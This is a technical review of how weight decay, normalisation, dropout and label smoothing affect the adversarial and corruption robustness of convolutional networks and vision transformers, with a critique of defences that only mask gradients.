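Batch normalisation stops the size of a convolution's weights from affecting its output. Weight decay still makes normalised networks more accurate, mainly because it changes how fast they learn. Transformers have their normalisation in a different place, and the size of their attention weights does affect their output.

### Scale invariance and the effective learning rate

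Let $f(w)$ be the network's output as a function of the weights $w$ of one convolution with batch normalisation after it. For any positive number $a$,

$$f(aw)=f(w).$$

The name for this property is scale invariance. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so it is not quite exact.) Differentiating the loss $L$ gives two consequences:

$$w\cdot\nabla L(w)=0,\qquad \nabla L(aw)=\tfrac1a\,\nabla L(w).$$

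The gradient is at right angles to the weights, because lengthening them leaves the loss unchanged. Longer weights also have smaller gradients.

Only the direction of $w$ affects the output, so a training step changes the output only by turning $w$. Doubling the length of $w$ halves the gradient, so at the same learning rate $\eta$ the step is half as long. Because $w$ is also twice as long, it turns only a quarter as far. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to $\eta/\|w\|^2$.

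A step at right angles to $w$ always lengthens it. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. With a decay coefficient of $\lambda$, they settle at the length where growth and shrinkage balance:

$$\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2\approx 2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\eta\|\nabla L\|}{\|w\|}\approx\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The fraction is the angle of one step in radians, and *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same expression for it. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, typical values for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, ignoring momentum. Doubling the weight decay increases the angle as much as doubling the learning rate does.

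Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed this out and concluded that an L2 penalty "has no regularizing effect when combined with normalization". The penalty changes the effective learning rate instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, measured this change in a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Without decay, the first layer's effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs. With decay, it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled drops. They found that this difference explained nearly all of the accuracy gained from decay. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate depends less strongly on the weight norm, scaling as $1/\|w\|$ rather than $1/\|w\|^2$.

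Weight decay cannot make a normalised layer more robust simply by shrinking its weights. The layer's output changes with its input at a rate of $\gamma\|w\|/\sigma$, where $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from the batch, which grows in proportion to $\|w\|$. The ratio $\sigma/\|w\|$ is the spread of the layer's inputs along the direction of $w$, so a filter magnifies changes most when it points in a direction in which the inputs hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries leaned in such directions. Decay could still affect robustness by changing the filters' directions, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this to help rather than harm.

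The last layer, which turns features into logits, is an exception because no normalisation follows it. The scale of its weights still affects the logits, so weight decay shrinks the logits as it does in a linear classifier.

### Query and key weights

A pre-norm transformer block applies layer normalisation to the input of the attention weights. With $u=\operatorname{LN}(z)$, the score between patches $i$ and $j$ is

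$$s_{ij}=\frac{(u_iW_Q)\cdot(u_jW_K)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Layer normalisation controls the size of $u$, but nothing rescales the queries and keys afterwards. Halving both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ therefore quarters every score. Suppose a patch divides its attention between two others whose scores differ by 4. The softmax gives the higher-scoring one 0.98 of the attention. After the halving, the gap is 1 and the share is 0.73. In a convolution with batch normalisation after it, the same halving would have had no effect. (A transformer that also normalised its queries and keys would lose this dependence.)

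The two-patch example gives mixed evidence on whether decay makes attention harder to manipulate. If $g$ is the gap between the scores, the larger share is $a=1/(1+e^{-g})$. An attacker needs the same perturbation to give the two patches equal shares before and after the halving, because the gap and the attacker's effect on it both shrink by a factor of four. But the damage is smaller after the halving, because the larger share falls from 0.73 to 0.5 instead of from 0.98 to 0.5.

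Very small perturbations change this patch's attention more after the halving. The share changes with the gap at a rate of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.197 at a gap of 1. The same perturbation changes the gap only a quarter as much after the halving, which reduces the second figure to 0.049. The patch's attention is still almost three times as sensitive as before, because the softmax was originally close to its limit and hardly responded. For original gaps below about 2.8, halving the weights reduces the sensitivity, and at a gap of zero it reduces it fourfold. Halving the weights therefore lowers the greatest possible sensitivity, which Lipschitz bounds for attention limit, but the sensitivity on a particular image can rise or fall.

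These figures come from rescaling a trained network. Weight decay acts throughout training, so the gradient can increase the weights again wherever sharp attention lowers the loss.

### Weight decay and low-rank attention

The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves every score the same but changes the L2 penalty. If two numbers $a$ and $b$ have a fixed product $s$, the penalty $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is smallest when they are equal in size, and its value is then $|s|$. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore acts like an L1 penalty on their product.

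Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved the matrix version. It concerns the singular values of the product, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. For matrices $A$ and $B$, every local minimum of

$$L(AB^\top)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big)$$

corresponds to a local minimum of the loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the singular values of $AB^\top$, among the matrices that such a product can form. Like an L1 penalty on weights, this drives the small singular values to zero. The number of non-zero ones is the rank. Kobayashi and colleagues also showed that the two penalised losses approach each other exponentially fast under idealised continuous training, provided the matrices stay bounded, so the pressure toward low rank begins long before training converges.

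They solved a two-layer linear network in full. With suitably standardised inputs, training subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value of the target and sets any smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. If the target has singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, $\lambda=0.5$ leaves 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. A single matrix with the same L2 penalty would instead divide all five by 1.5 and keep its full rank.

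The theorems are about an L2 penalty, whereas transformers are usually trained with AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues could extend the result to AdamW's equilibrium only under simplifying assumptions, but their experiments agree with it. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 24 hours and varied the weight decay on its attention layers alone. More decay lowered the rank of both the query-key product and the value-output product, with rank measured as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total. A language model with 125 million parameters showed the same effect. Its predictions got slightly worse once the decay on attention went above 0.1, but more decay on the MLP layers continued to help.

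At ordinary settings, weight decay may only slightly reduce the rank of attention matrices. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that these matrices were nearly full-rank at the default decay of 0.1. Raising the decay to 1.0 cut the rank of the query-key product roughly in half.

None of these experiments included an attack, so any benefit for robustness is conjecture. Low rank means that fewer directions in a patch's vector can influence the attention scores, but an attacker needs only one, and the largest singular value limits how much damage a change in that direction can do. In the linear example, the penalty reduces the largest value from 1 to 0.5. A real network could lose many small singular values and still keep a large one that an attacker can exploit.

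### Batch normalisation and vulnerability

Batch normalisation may also reduce adversarial robustness independently of its effect on weight decay. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same networks with and without it and attacked them with 20-step PGD. They used VGG networks, plain stacks of convolutions that predate batch normalisation. An eight-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 gained 0.8 percentage points of clean accuracy from normalisation, reaching 88.7%, but its accuracy under an L∞ attack fell from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy under attack fell from 27.1% to about 10%. Increasing the initial learning rate tenfold for the normalised networks did not close the gap.

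The attack was weak by current standards. Galloway and colleagues set the perturbation limit to 0.03 after rescaling the pixels to unit variance, which is roughly 2/255 on CIFAR-10 images. This small limit explains why ordinary networks kept so much accuracy. They said they did not intend a formal security evaluation, but they tested for gradient masking using pretrained ImageNet networks. Adversarial examples made for an 11-layer VGG without normalisation reduced the normalised version to 42.4% accuracy, while examples made for the normalised version left the network without normalisation at 58.8%. Masked gradients in the target cannot explain that difference, because the attacker never used the target's gradients.

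Galloway and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation harms robustness by discarding information about the size of signals and distorting the distances between images. The experiments are stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation.

A smaller experiment tested weight decay and batch normalisation together. It used a fully connected network with two hidden layers, MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, and a 100-step gradient attack with an L∞ limit of 0.1. The normalised version had batch normalisation in only one hidden layer.

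| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Noisy images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | none | 98.2% | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| No batch normalisation | L2 coefficient 0.01 | 97.6% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| One normalised layer | none | 98.2% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| One normalised layer | L2 coefficient 0.01 | 96.2% | 90.2% | 66.2% |

Decay added 34.7 points under attack without batch normalisation and 57.6 points with it. If scale invariance fully explained decay's effect, the gain should have been smaller with batch normalisation. Galloway and colleagues pointed out that networks rarely normalise every layer, so decay can still reduce the logits through the unnormalised layers. In this network, those were the other hidden layer and the output layer. The result is good evidence that decay helps small, partly normalised networks on an easy dataset, but it may not apply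 to a ResNet, which has batch normalisation after every convolution.

### Delayed robustness

Grokking is a late jump in test accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training set. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reported a similar jump in robust accuracy, called delayed robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images without batch normalisation or weight decay, accuracy on PGD examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and had nearly reached clean accuracy after 200,000.

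Their explanation starts from the fact that each unit in a ReLU network switches on or off at a boundary in the space of images, and the network is linear between boundaries. To estimate how many boundaries lie near an image, they placed a small frame of points around it and counted the units that were on at some points and off at others. This count typically fell at first, rose while the network fitted its training images, and then fell again as the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered near the borders between classes. Robust accuracy rose during the second fall. With fewer boundaries nearby, the network behaves more like a linear function around an image, although that function can still be steep.

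When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to the ResNet-18 and to a smaller convolutional network, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean, which moves each unit's boundary to the middle of the data. The typical distance from the inputs to that boundary is $\sigma/\|w\|$, the ratio that sets the layer's sensitivity.

Their findings on weight decay are less consistent. For a fully connected network on MNIST, they reported that increasing the decay from 0 to 1 delayed the onset of robustness. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they first wrote that decay could delay or hasten the movement of the boundaries, depending on its strength. Elsewhere they wrote that more decay delayed or removed this movement. The plots behind these statements track the boundaries, not robust accuracy.

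Other work on grokking suggests that weight decay should help. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) links a falling weight norm to smaller errors when the inputs change slightly. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate rather than the weight norm. Decay raises that rate, so by this explanation it should make grokking happen sooner. But both papers concern the late jump in ordinary accuracy, which may not have the same cause as the jump in robust accuracy.

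The robustness may also be smaller than it appears. It would be remarkable for an undefended ResNet-18 to be almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, given that adversarial training is so demanding and achieves much less. Long training without weight decay makes logits grow, and large logits can leave PGD without a usable gradient. Weight decay would limit that growth and delay the apparent robustness, which is the pattern Humayun and colleagues reported in their MNIST network. They ran AutoAttack in one setting and found that accuracy under it also rose late in training, so some of the effect is probably real, but the near-parity with clean accuracy may not be.

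Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the observation using a shortened AutoAttack throughout, with ten steps for each gradient-based attack. Late in training, accuracy under attack rose in a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, two vision transformers and a small GPT (a text-predicting transformer). It rose in the transformers even though they kept their layer normalisation. However, the limit on image attacks was 0.0025 (about 0.64/255), less than a twelfth of the standard 8/255, so the improvement is little evidence of robustness under the usual threat model.

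The same networks developed massive activations, a few internal values far larger than the rest, which Fahradyan and colleagues proposed as the cause. As with a linear classifier, the distance from an input $x$ to a unit's boundary is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$. If one coordinate of $x$ is very large, this distance is large for every unit that gives that coordinate enough weight. Their theorem makes this argument precise for fully connected residual networks but does not cover attention or normalisation.

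To test the idea, they set the four largest activations of a small vision transformer to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, and the number of nearby boundaries rose from 47.6 to 62.0. Zeroing four random activations changed little. But zeroing the largest four also reduced clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so part of the lost stability may come from general damage to the network. The vision transformers and the GPT were trained without weight decay, so the experiments don't show whether decay postpones robustness in a transformer.

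### Removing weight decay from a normalised network

Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, ran a more direct comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with the usual weight decay of 0.0005 and again with none, using three random seeds for each. They did the same with two seeds for WRN-28-10, a wider and deeper residual network. Both networks have batch normalisation. Their third network was ViT-S/4, a small vision transformer with 4-by-4 patches.

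They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, and on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. They also measured how steeply the margin (the correct logit minus the largest other logit) changes with the pixels, and divided this by the average margin. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect this relative slope.

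| Network | Weight decay | Clean | Gaussian noise | All corruptions | Relative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | 95.3% | 69.4% | 74.9% | 10.4 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 92.5% | 76.3% | 72.3% | 4.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.0005 | 96.3% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 16.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | none | 94.0% | 69.6% | 72.7% | 7.5 |
| ViT-S/4 | 0.05 | 90.3% | 77.3% | 79.0% | 4.4 |

Removing weight decay lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by almost three points, raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise by seven, and more than halved the slope. The wide network changed in the same direction, but it gained only three points under Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on the noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C did not change. Average accuracy over all the corruptions fell in both networks, so the benefit was specific to noise.

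This contradicts the MNIST experiment, where decay improved accuracy on noisy images even with a normalised layer. The difference in normalisation is one possible reason. In these ResNets every layer except the last is normalised, so decay mainly raises the effective learning rate. A higher rate could plausibly make the function steeper, but another of Kim and Kratsios's runs gives this little support. Tripling the ResNet-18's learning rate to 0.3 changed its accuracy under noise from 69.4% to 68.5% and its slope from 10.4 to 11.0, both within the variation between seeds. The strength of the penalty also differed twentyfold between the two experiments, and the cause of the contradiction remains unsettled.

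Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation had a larger effect than removing weight decay. Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image instead of across a batch, but the preceding convolution is still scale-invariant. The ResNet-18 with group normalisation reached 78.6% accuracy under Gaussian noise and 82.5% over all corruptions, and lost one point of clean accuracy. Some of the fragility of these networks therefore seems to come from the batch statistics rather than scale invariance. However, the slope doubled to 20.7 even though accuracy under noise improved.

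The slope does not reliably predict accuracy under noise in other runs either. Label smoothing raised the vision transformer's slope from 4.4 to 18.8, but accuracy under noise stayed at about 77%. In the two residual networks on CIFAR-10, it raised the slope by around half and left accuracy under noise within a point of the baseline. The paper's own training penalty, which discourages the margin from bending along random directions, raised the transformer's accuracy under noise to 85.7% and its slope to 10.9. With this penalty, the ResNet-18 reached 82.5% under noise with no loss of clean accuracy, a better result than removing weight decay gave, but training took about three times as long.

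Random noise is also a weaker test than an adversarial attack. For a classifier that is linear near an image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically moves the score by 0.05 times the length of the gradient. An attacker with the usual L2 limit of 0.5 can move it ten times as far, even though the noise is more than five times as long as the attacker's perturbation, because almost all of the noise points in directions that barely affect the score. The networks without decay might also resist small attacks better, since their relative slope was half as large and a lower relative slope usually means a more distant boundary, but Kim and Kratsios ran no adversarial attack.

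They also did not train a vision transformer without weight decay. The transformer's better accuracy under noise can't be attributed to attention either, because they trained it for 300 epochs with AdamW, stronger image augmentation and stochastic depth. Removing stochastic depth lowered its accuracy under noise by 1.4 points and its clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

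## Dropout and label smoothing compared across architectures

Dropout and label smoothing do not act on the weights directly, so the argument from scale invariance gives no reason to expect convolutional networks and transformers to respond to them differently. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reports a broad test of whether they do.

### Switching one technique on or off

Tang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with and without each technique, keeping every other setting fixed. They tested label smoothing on four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, RegNetX-3200M, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV3), the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16. A Mixer cuts the image into patches as a vision transformer does, but it shares information between them through small fully connected networks instead of attention. They tested dropout on the same transformer and Mixer but on only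 two convolutional networks, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0. Both are lightweight, so the dropout results may not apply to a ResNet.

They ran nine attacks, including FGSM, AutoAttack and three versions of PGD, each at L∞ limits of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Their robustness score is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that stay correct under it. For random corruption they used ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. The ImageNet-C score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so a score of 40 means the network made 60% as many errors as AlexNet.

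Dropout slightly lowered adversarial robustness in most cases across all three families. On corrupted images, it improved the transformer and the Mixer but showed no clear pattern in the convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 gained the most, rising from 29.9 to 40.5, close to the 41.4 of an ordinary ResNet-50.

The transformer probably overfitted more than ResNet-50. Without dropout it classified 66.7% of clean images correctly, against 76.3% for ResNet-50, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found that transformers trained on ImageNet alone need strong regularisation. Other changes that usually reduce overfitting gave similar results: AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image; ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million pictures; and the full transformer recipe, which combines several kinds of image augmentation with other regularisers.

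| Change in training | Network | Corruption score | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | ViT-B/16 | 29.9 to 40.5 | slightly lower in most cases |
| AugMix | Mixer-B/16 | 26.6 to 40.3 | lower in most cases |
| AugMix | ResNet-50 | 41.4 to 44.3 | lower in most cases |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 29.9 to 50.2 | lower in the worst case |
| Full transformer recipe | ViT-B/16 | 30.0 to 41.5 | 22.3% to 18.7% in the worst case |

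The worst-case score counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack of a given size. The figures in the last row are for the smallest size. At the middle size, both transformers kept less than 0.1% of their correct answers. Training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images raised that figure to 22.3% for the transformer without the full recipe and 17.9% for the one with it.

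Some of these losses may come from the way robust accuracy is scored, which counts only images the model classifies correctly before the attack. The full recipe raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1%, and the newly correct images probably lower the average because they are close to a decision boundary, where attacks succeed easily. As a share of all test images, worst-case robust accuracy fell from 14.8% to 14.0%, rather than from 22.3% to 18.7%. The slight loss from dropout could shrink or vanish in the same way, but dropout would still not be a defence.

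The comparison between architecture families is also confounded by differences in training. Tang and colleagues trained the transformers and Mixers with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.05, and the convolutional networks with gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0001. In a separate test, switching MobileNetV3 to AdamW raised its robustness score under PGD from 11.4 to 21.6, but the same change usually made ResNet-50 and RegNetX less robust. The optimiser can therefore matter more than dropout did, and some of the apparent effect of attention may be due to AdamW.

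### Random damage and chosen damage

A linear classifier shows how dropout can help against random damage without helping against an attack. Suppose that dropout acts on the pixels and keeps each one with probability $q$. The score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ keeps its average value, but it now varies from draw to draw with variance

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2 .$$

The logistic loss curves upward, so this variation raises the average loss. Among weights with the same clean margin, training therefore tends to produce those with the least variation, which spread the score evenly over the pixels. In the earlier example with one strong pixel and a hundred weak ones, each weak pixel gets ten times the weight of the strong one. The table adds this classifier to the two from before, with $q=0.5$. All three have a clean margin of 0.5.

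| Weights | Standard deviation under dropout | L∞ change tolerated | L2 change tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pixel only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to the signal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Equal contributions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If a fault turns a random half of the pixels grey, the strong-pixel classifier guesses half the time, while the classifier with equal contributions loses about half its score and still gives the right answer. But an L∞ attacker can defeat the second classifier by changing each pixel by only 0.05, because each weak pixel carries a signal of 0.05 and the attacker can erase all hundred signals at once. Independent random draws almost never do this, which is also true of training on random noise.

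The example exaggerates the harm because real networks usually apply dropout to hidden features, which an attacker cannot change one by one, and ordinary training already uses many weak signals. Tang and colleagues measured only slight losses. The example still explains why a large gain on ImageNet-C can come with no gain under attack.

A study outside image classification also found that dropout had little effect. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested network intrusion detectors, which label traffic as harmless or malicious. They trained about 2,200 configurations of fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and a PGD variant without a random start. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 made no clear difference to the attacks' success. The five-layer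 network did slightly better with dropout, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. If those intervals pool different feature counts and attack sizes, as in the study's other comparisons, they are too wide to rule out a small effect.

Fewer layers, fewer features and ReLU units all made the detectors harder to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking. All three of their attacks use gradients, so the networks might have differed less under an attack that does not.

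### Label smoothing and gradients that mislead

Tang and colleagues found that label smoothing improved robustness against their attacks in most cases. The improvement was especially large for the Mixer. Under PGD at 2/255, Mixer-B/16 kept 0.2% of its correct answers without smoothing and 8.3% with it. Smoothing could have moved the decision boundary away from the images, or made the boundary harder for PGD to find.

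Smoothing limits how far the correct logit can rise above the others. Let $M_i=z_y-z_i$ be its lead over class $i$. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the smoothed loss as

$$\frac{s}{K}\sum_{i\neq y}M_i+\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-M_i}\Big).$$

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and always rewards a larger lead. The first term charges for it. If all the leads are equal, the two balance at

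$$M^*=\ln\!\Big(\frac{K}{s}-K+1\Big).$$

With ten classes, $M^*$ is about 4.5 at the usual $s=0.1$ and only 0.75 at $s=0.9$. Consistent with this, the logits in Fu and colleagues' networks ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at $s=0.9$.

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) attributes the benefit of label smoothing to smaller differences between the logits' gradients, "at least against gradient-based attack methods". Smaller logits alone are not a defence because, as in a linear classifier, shrinking them all by the same factor does not move the decision boundary. Smoothing adds robustness only if it shrinks the gradient differences proportionally more than the margin, which is the top logit's lead over the others. In Kim and Kratsios's networks, however, label smoothing increased the margin's gradient relative to the margin's size.

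Smoothing can still weaken an attack in at least two ways. One concerns the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is a mixture of directions toward all the wrong classes:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y).$$

In a network trained without label smoothing, a wrong class with a logit 4 above the other wrong classes gets about 55 times as much weight in the loss gradient as each of them, so PGD pushes the input mainly toward that class. In a network that exactly matches its smoothed targets at $s=0.9$, each of the nine wrong classes has a probability of 0.09. PGD then pushes toward all of them at once, and the directions can partly cancel.

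The other way is a plateau. Training holds the lead near $M^*$ wherever there are training images, so the lead may be almost flat around an image and drop steeply only near the boundary. For example, one network's lead might grow in proportion to the distance $d$ from the boundary, while another's follows $M^*\tanh(kd)$. Both leads are zero at $d=0$, so the two networks make the same decisions everywhere. But at $kd=5$, the second lead's slope is about 5,500 times smaller than at the boundary. Any small irrelevant ripple is steeper than that and determines the direction of PGD's step. Taking the sign of the gradient makes the step full-sized but can't correct its direction.

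Fu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with $s=0.9$, the value that did best against PGD. They compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design, using an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD with a margin loss, 20 steps | 74.1% | 50.7% |
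| Margin loss with changing target classes, 18 restarts | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD, 100 steps | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |
| Margin loss from varied starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.1% |

The network looks far more robust than the adversarially trained one under weaker attacks, but it has almost no robustness against stronger ones. Switching to a margin loss, which pushes only toward the strongest wrong class and so avoids mixed directions, helped the attack by less than a point. Varying the starting points helped the attack most. These results fit a plateau better than a fault in the cross-entropy loss, although Fu and colleagues wrote that they had not found the cause.

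Two of the rows would have been warning signs even without the strongest attack. One-step FGSM should not beat 20 steps of PGD, and adversarial examples made for a different network should not beat those made for the network itself. Athalye and colleagues list both anomalies among the typical symptoms of masked gradients. Real robustness looks more like the right-hand column, where accuracy hardly changes between the stronger attacks.

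Another good check is an attack that uses only the predicted class, because it doesn't rely on the size or slope of the logits. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports such a test of defensive distillation, an older defence that trains one network on another's softened outputs and then scales up the logits. FGSM failed completely against the distilled networks, but the decision-based attack succeeded with changes fairly similar in size to those it needed against ordinary networks.

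Fu and colleagues still recommended label smoothing for users who need a low level of protection quickly and with few resources. Their own results make this hard to accept, because an attacker who can train an ordinary network on similar data could reduce the smoothed network's accuracy to about 8% without seeing its gradients.

This doesn't prove that the Mixer's gain was false. Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect only above $s=0.3$, while Tang and colleagues used $s=0.1$ and had a thousand classes, where $M^*$ is about 9.1. But Tang and colleagues' PGD attack was not strong, because it took 20 steps of $3\varepsilon/40$. A pixel could therefore move by at most $1.5\varepsilon$ from its random starting value, when it may need to move by $2\varepsilon$.

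Tang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack and computed worst-case scores with and without smoothing, but they published these results only as charts. They do report that the middle-sized baseline Mixer kept 0.1% of its correct answers in the worst case. It is unclear whether this baseline was trained with smoothing, because their appendix lists label smoothing of 0.1 for all the baseline architectures, whereas the main text describes the baselines as free of extra techniques. If it was, nearly all of the 8.3% disappears under the full set of attacks, although that set also includes L1 and L2 attacks; otherwise, the 0.1% is not evidence about smoothing's effect. The 8.3% is weak evidence of robustness until someone publishes AutoAttack figures for the two Mixers.

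(Label smoothing can mask gradients in adversarial training too, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a network built to demonstrate it.)

### Dropout left on at test time

Some defences keep dropout running after training, so that the attacker faces a network that changes with every query. In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) chose separate dropout rates for training and testing. They tested this defence against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, with rates of 0.3 in training and 0.5 in testing, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 13.89%, and accuracy dropped by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 43.33%.

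*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) introduced a related method that needs no retraining. Pruning is more likely to keep large activations, whereas defensive dropout ignores their size, as *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) points out. In a layer with activations $h_j$, pruning makes $r$ random draws, each of which picks unit $j$ with probability $p_j=|h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$. It sets units that were never picked to zero and divides each remaining activation by its probability of being kept, $1-(1-p_j)^r$, so that its expected value is unchanged.

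An attacker has to fix the image before the network makes its random draws. What the attack needs is therefore the gradient averaged over all possible draws, $\mu$. The gradient $g$ from a single draw is correct on average but may point almost anywhere. If $V$ is the average squared distance between $g$ and $\mu$, the mean of $K$ independent gradients has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_K-\mu\|_2^2=\frac{V}{K}.$$

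An attack that samples one dropout mask per step can fail even when adversarial examples are close by, and averaging over more masks lets the attack find them. The randomness increases the computation the attack needs but does not necessarily move the decision boundary.

Wang and colleagues called the high variance of the gradients the key to their defence, but an attacker can remove that variance by averaging the gradients. Their MNIST result also shows a symptom listed by Athalye and colleagues, which is that an unlimited attack does not always succeed. The Carlini-Wagner attack can change an image by any amount within the valid range of the pixels, so it could in principle turn a three into a seven. Its success rate of 13.89% therefore suggests that the search was failing, which makes the result poor evidence that defensive dropout makes a network robust.

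Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning by averaging ten gradients per step, and reported an accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.031$, or about 8/255. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that this test had used a weakened version of the defence. The re-implementation did not average predictions over many random passes, as the original does. Without that averaging, it needed twice the recommended number of draws to keep clean accuracy at about 83%, so it pruned too little.

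Against the correct version, the attack succeeded less than half the time even after 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial examples made for the same network without pruning, and 70% of them worked, a common sign that the weights were still vulnerable and only the gradients were unhelpful. When they changed the attack to use gradients from the unpruned network while checking its progress on the pruned one, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

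Randomly resizing and padding the input did no better. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence by averaging over the random choices, which cut accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero. They had listed the symptoms of masking as warnings, but later researchers began to treat the absence of symptoms as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list does not cover every case of masking and that passing it does not rule out masking in a defence based on noise.

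Recent work has tried to train networks to use noise well. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) started from an adversarially trained wide residual network with 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Adding Gaussian noise to its inputs at test time lowered accuracy to 39.0% under a version of AutoAttack for randomized networks. They then froze the network and trained small additional modules under noise, which raised accuracy to 70.0%. A smoothing filter on the input raised it to 76.1%, six points below clean accuracy.

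Part of that gain may arise because an attack has to average gradients over many noise draws. Ye and colleagues compared gradients from different draws on the same image, using the version without the filter. The average cosine between them was 0.43 for noise alone and 0.00095 with the trained modules, which means the gradients in the second case were almost perpendicular. If the gradients have similar lengths, $V/\|\mu\|^2$ is about 1.3 in the first case and about 1,050 in the second. In the second case, an attack would need roughly a thousand draws per step to shrink the error in its gradient to the size of the gradient itself. Ye and colleagues used up to 30, and accuracy was still falling, from 74.9% at 5 draws to 68.7% at 30. When they switched the noise off at test time, the unfiltered network scored 37.4%, less than the network they had started from.

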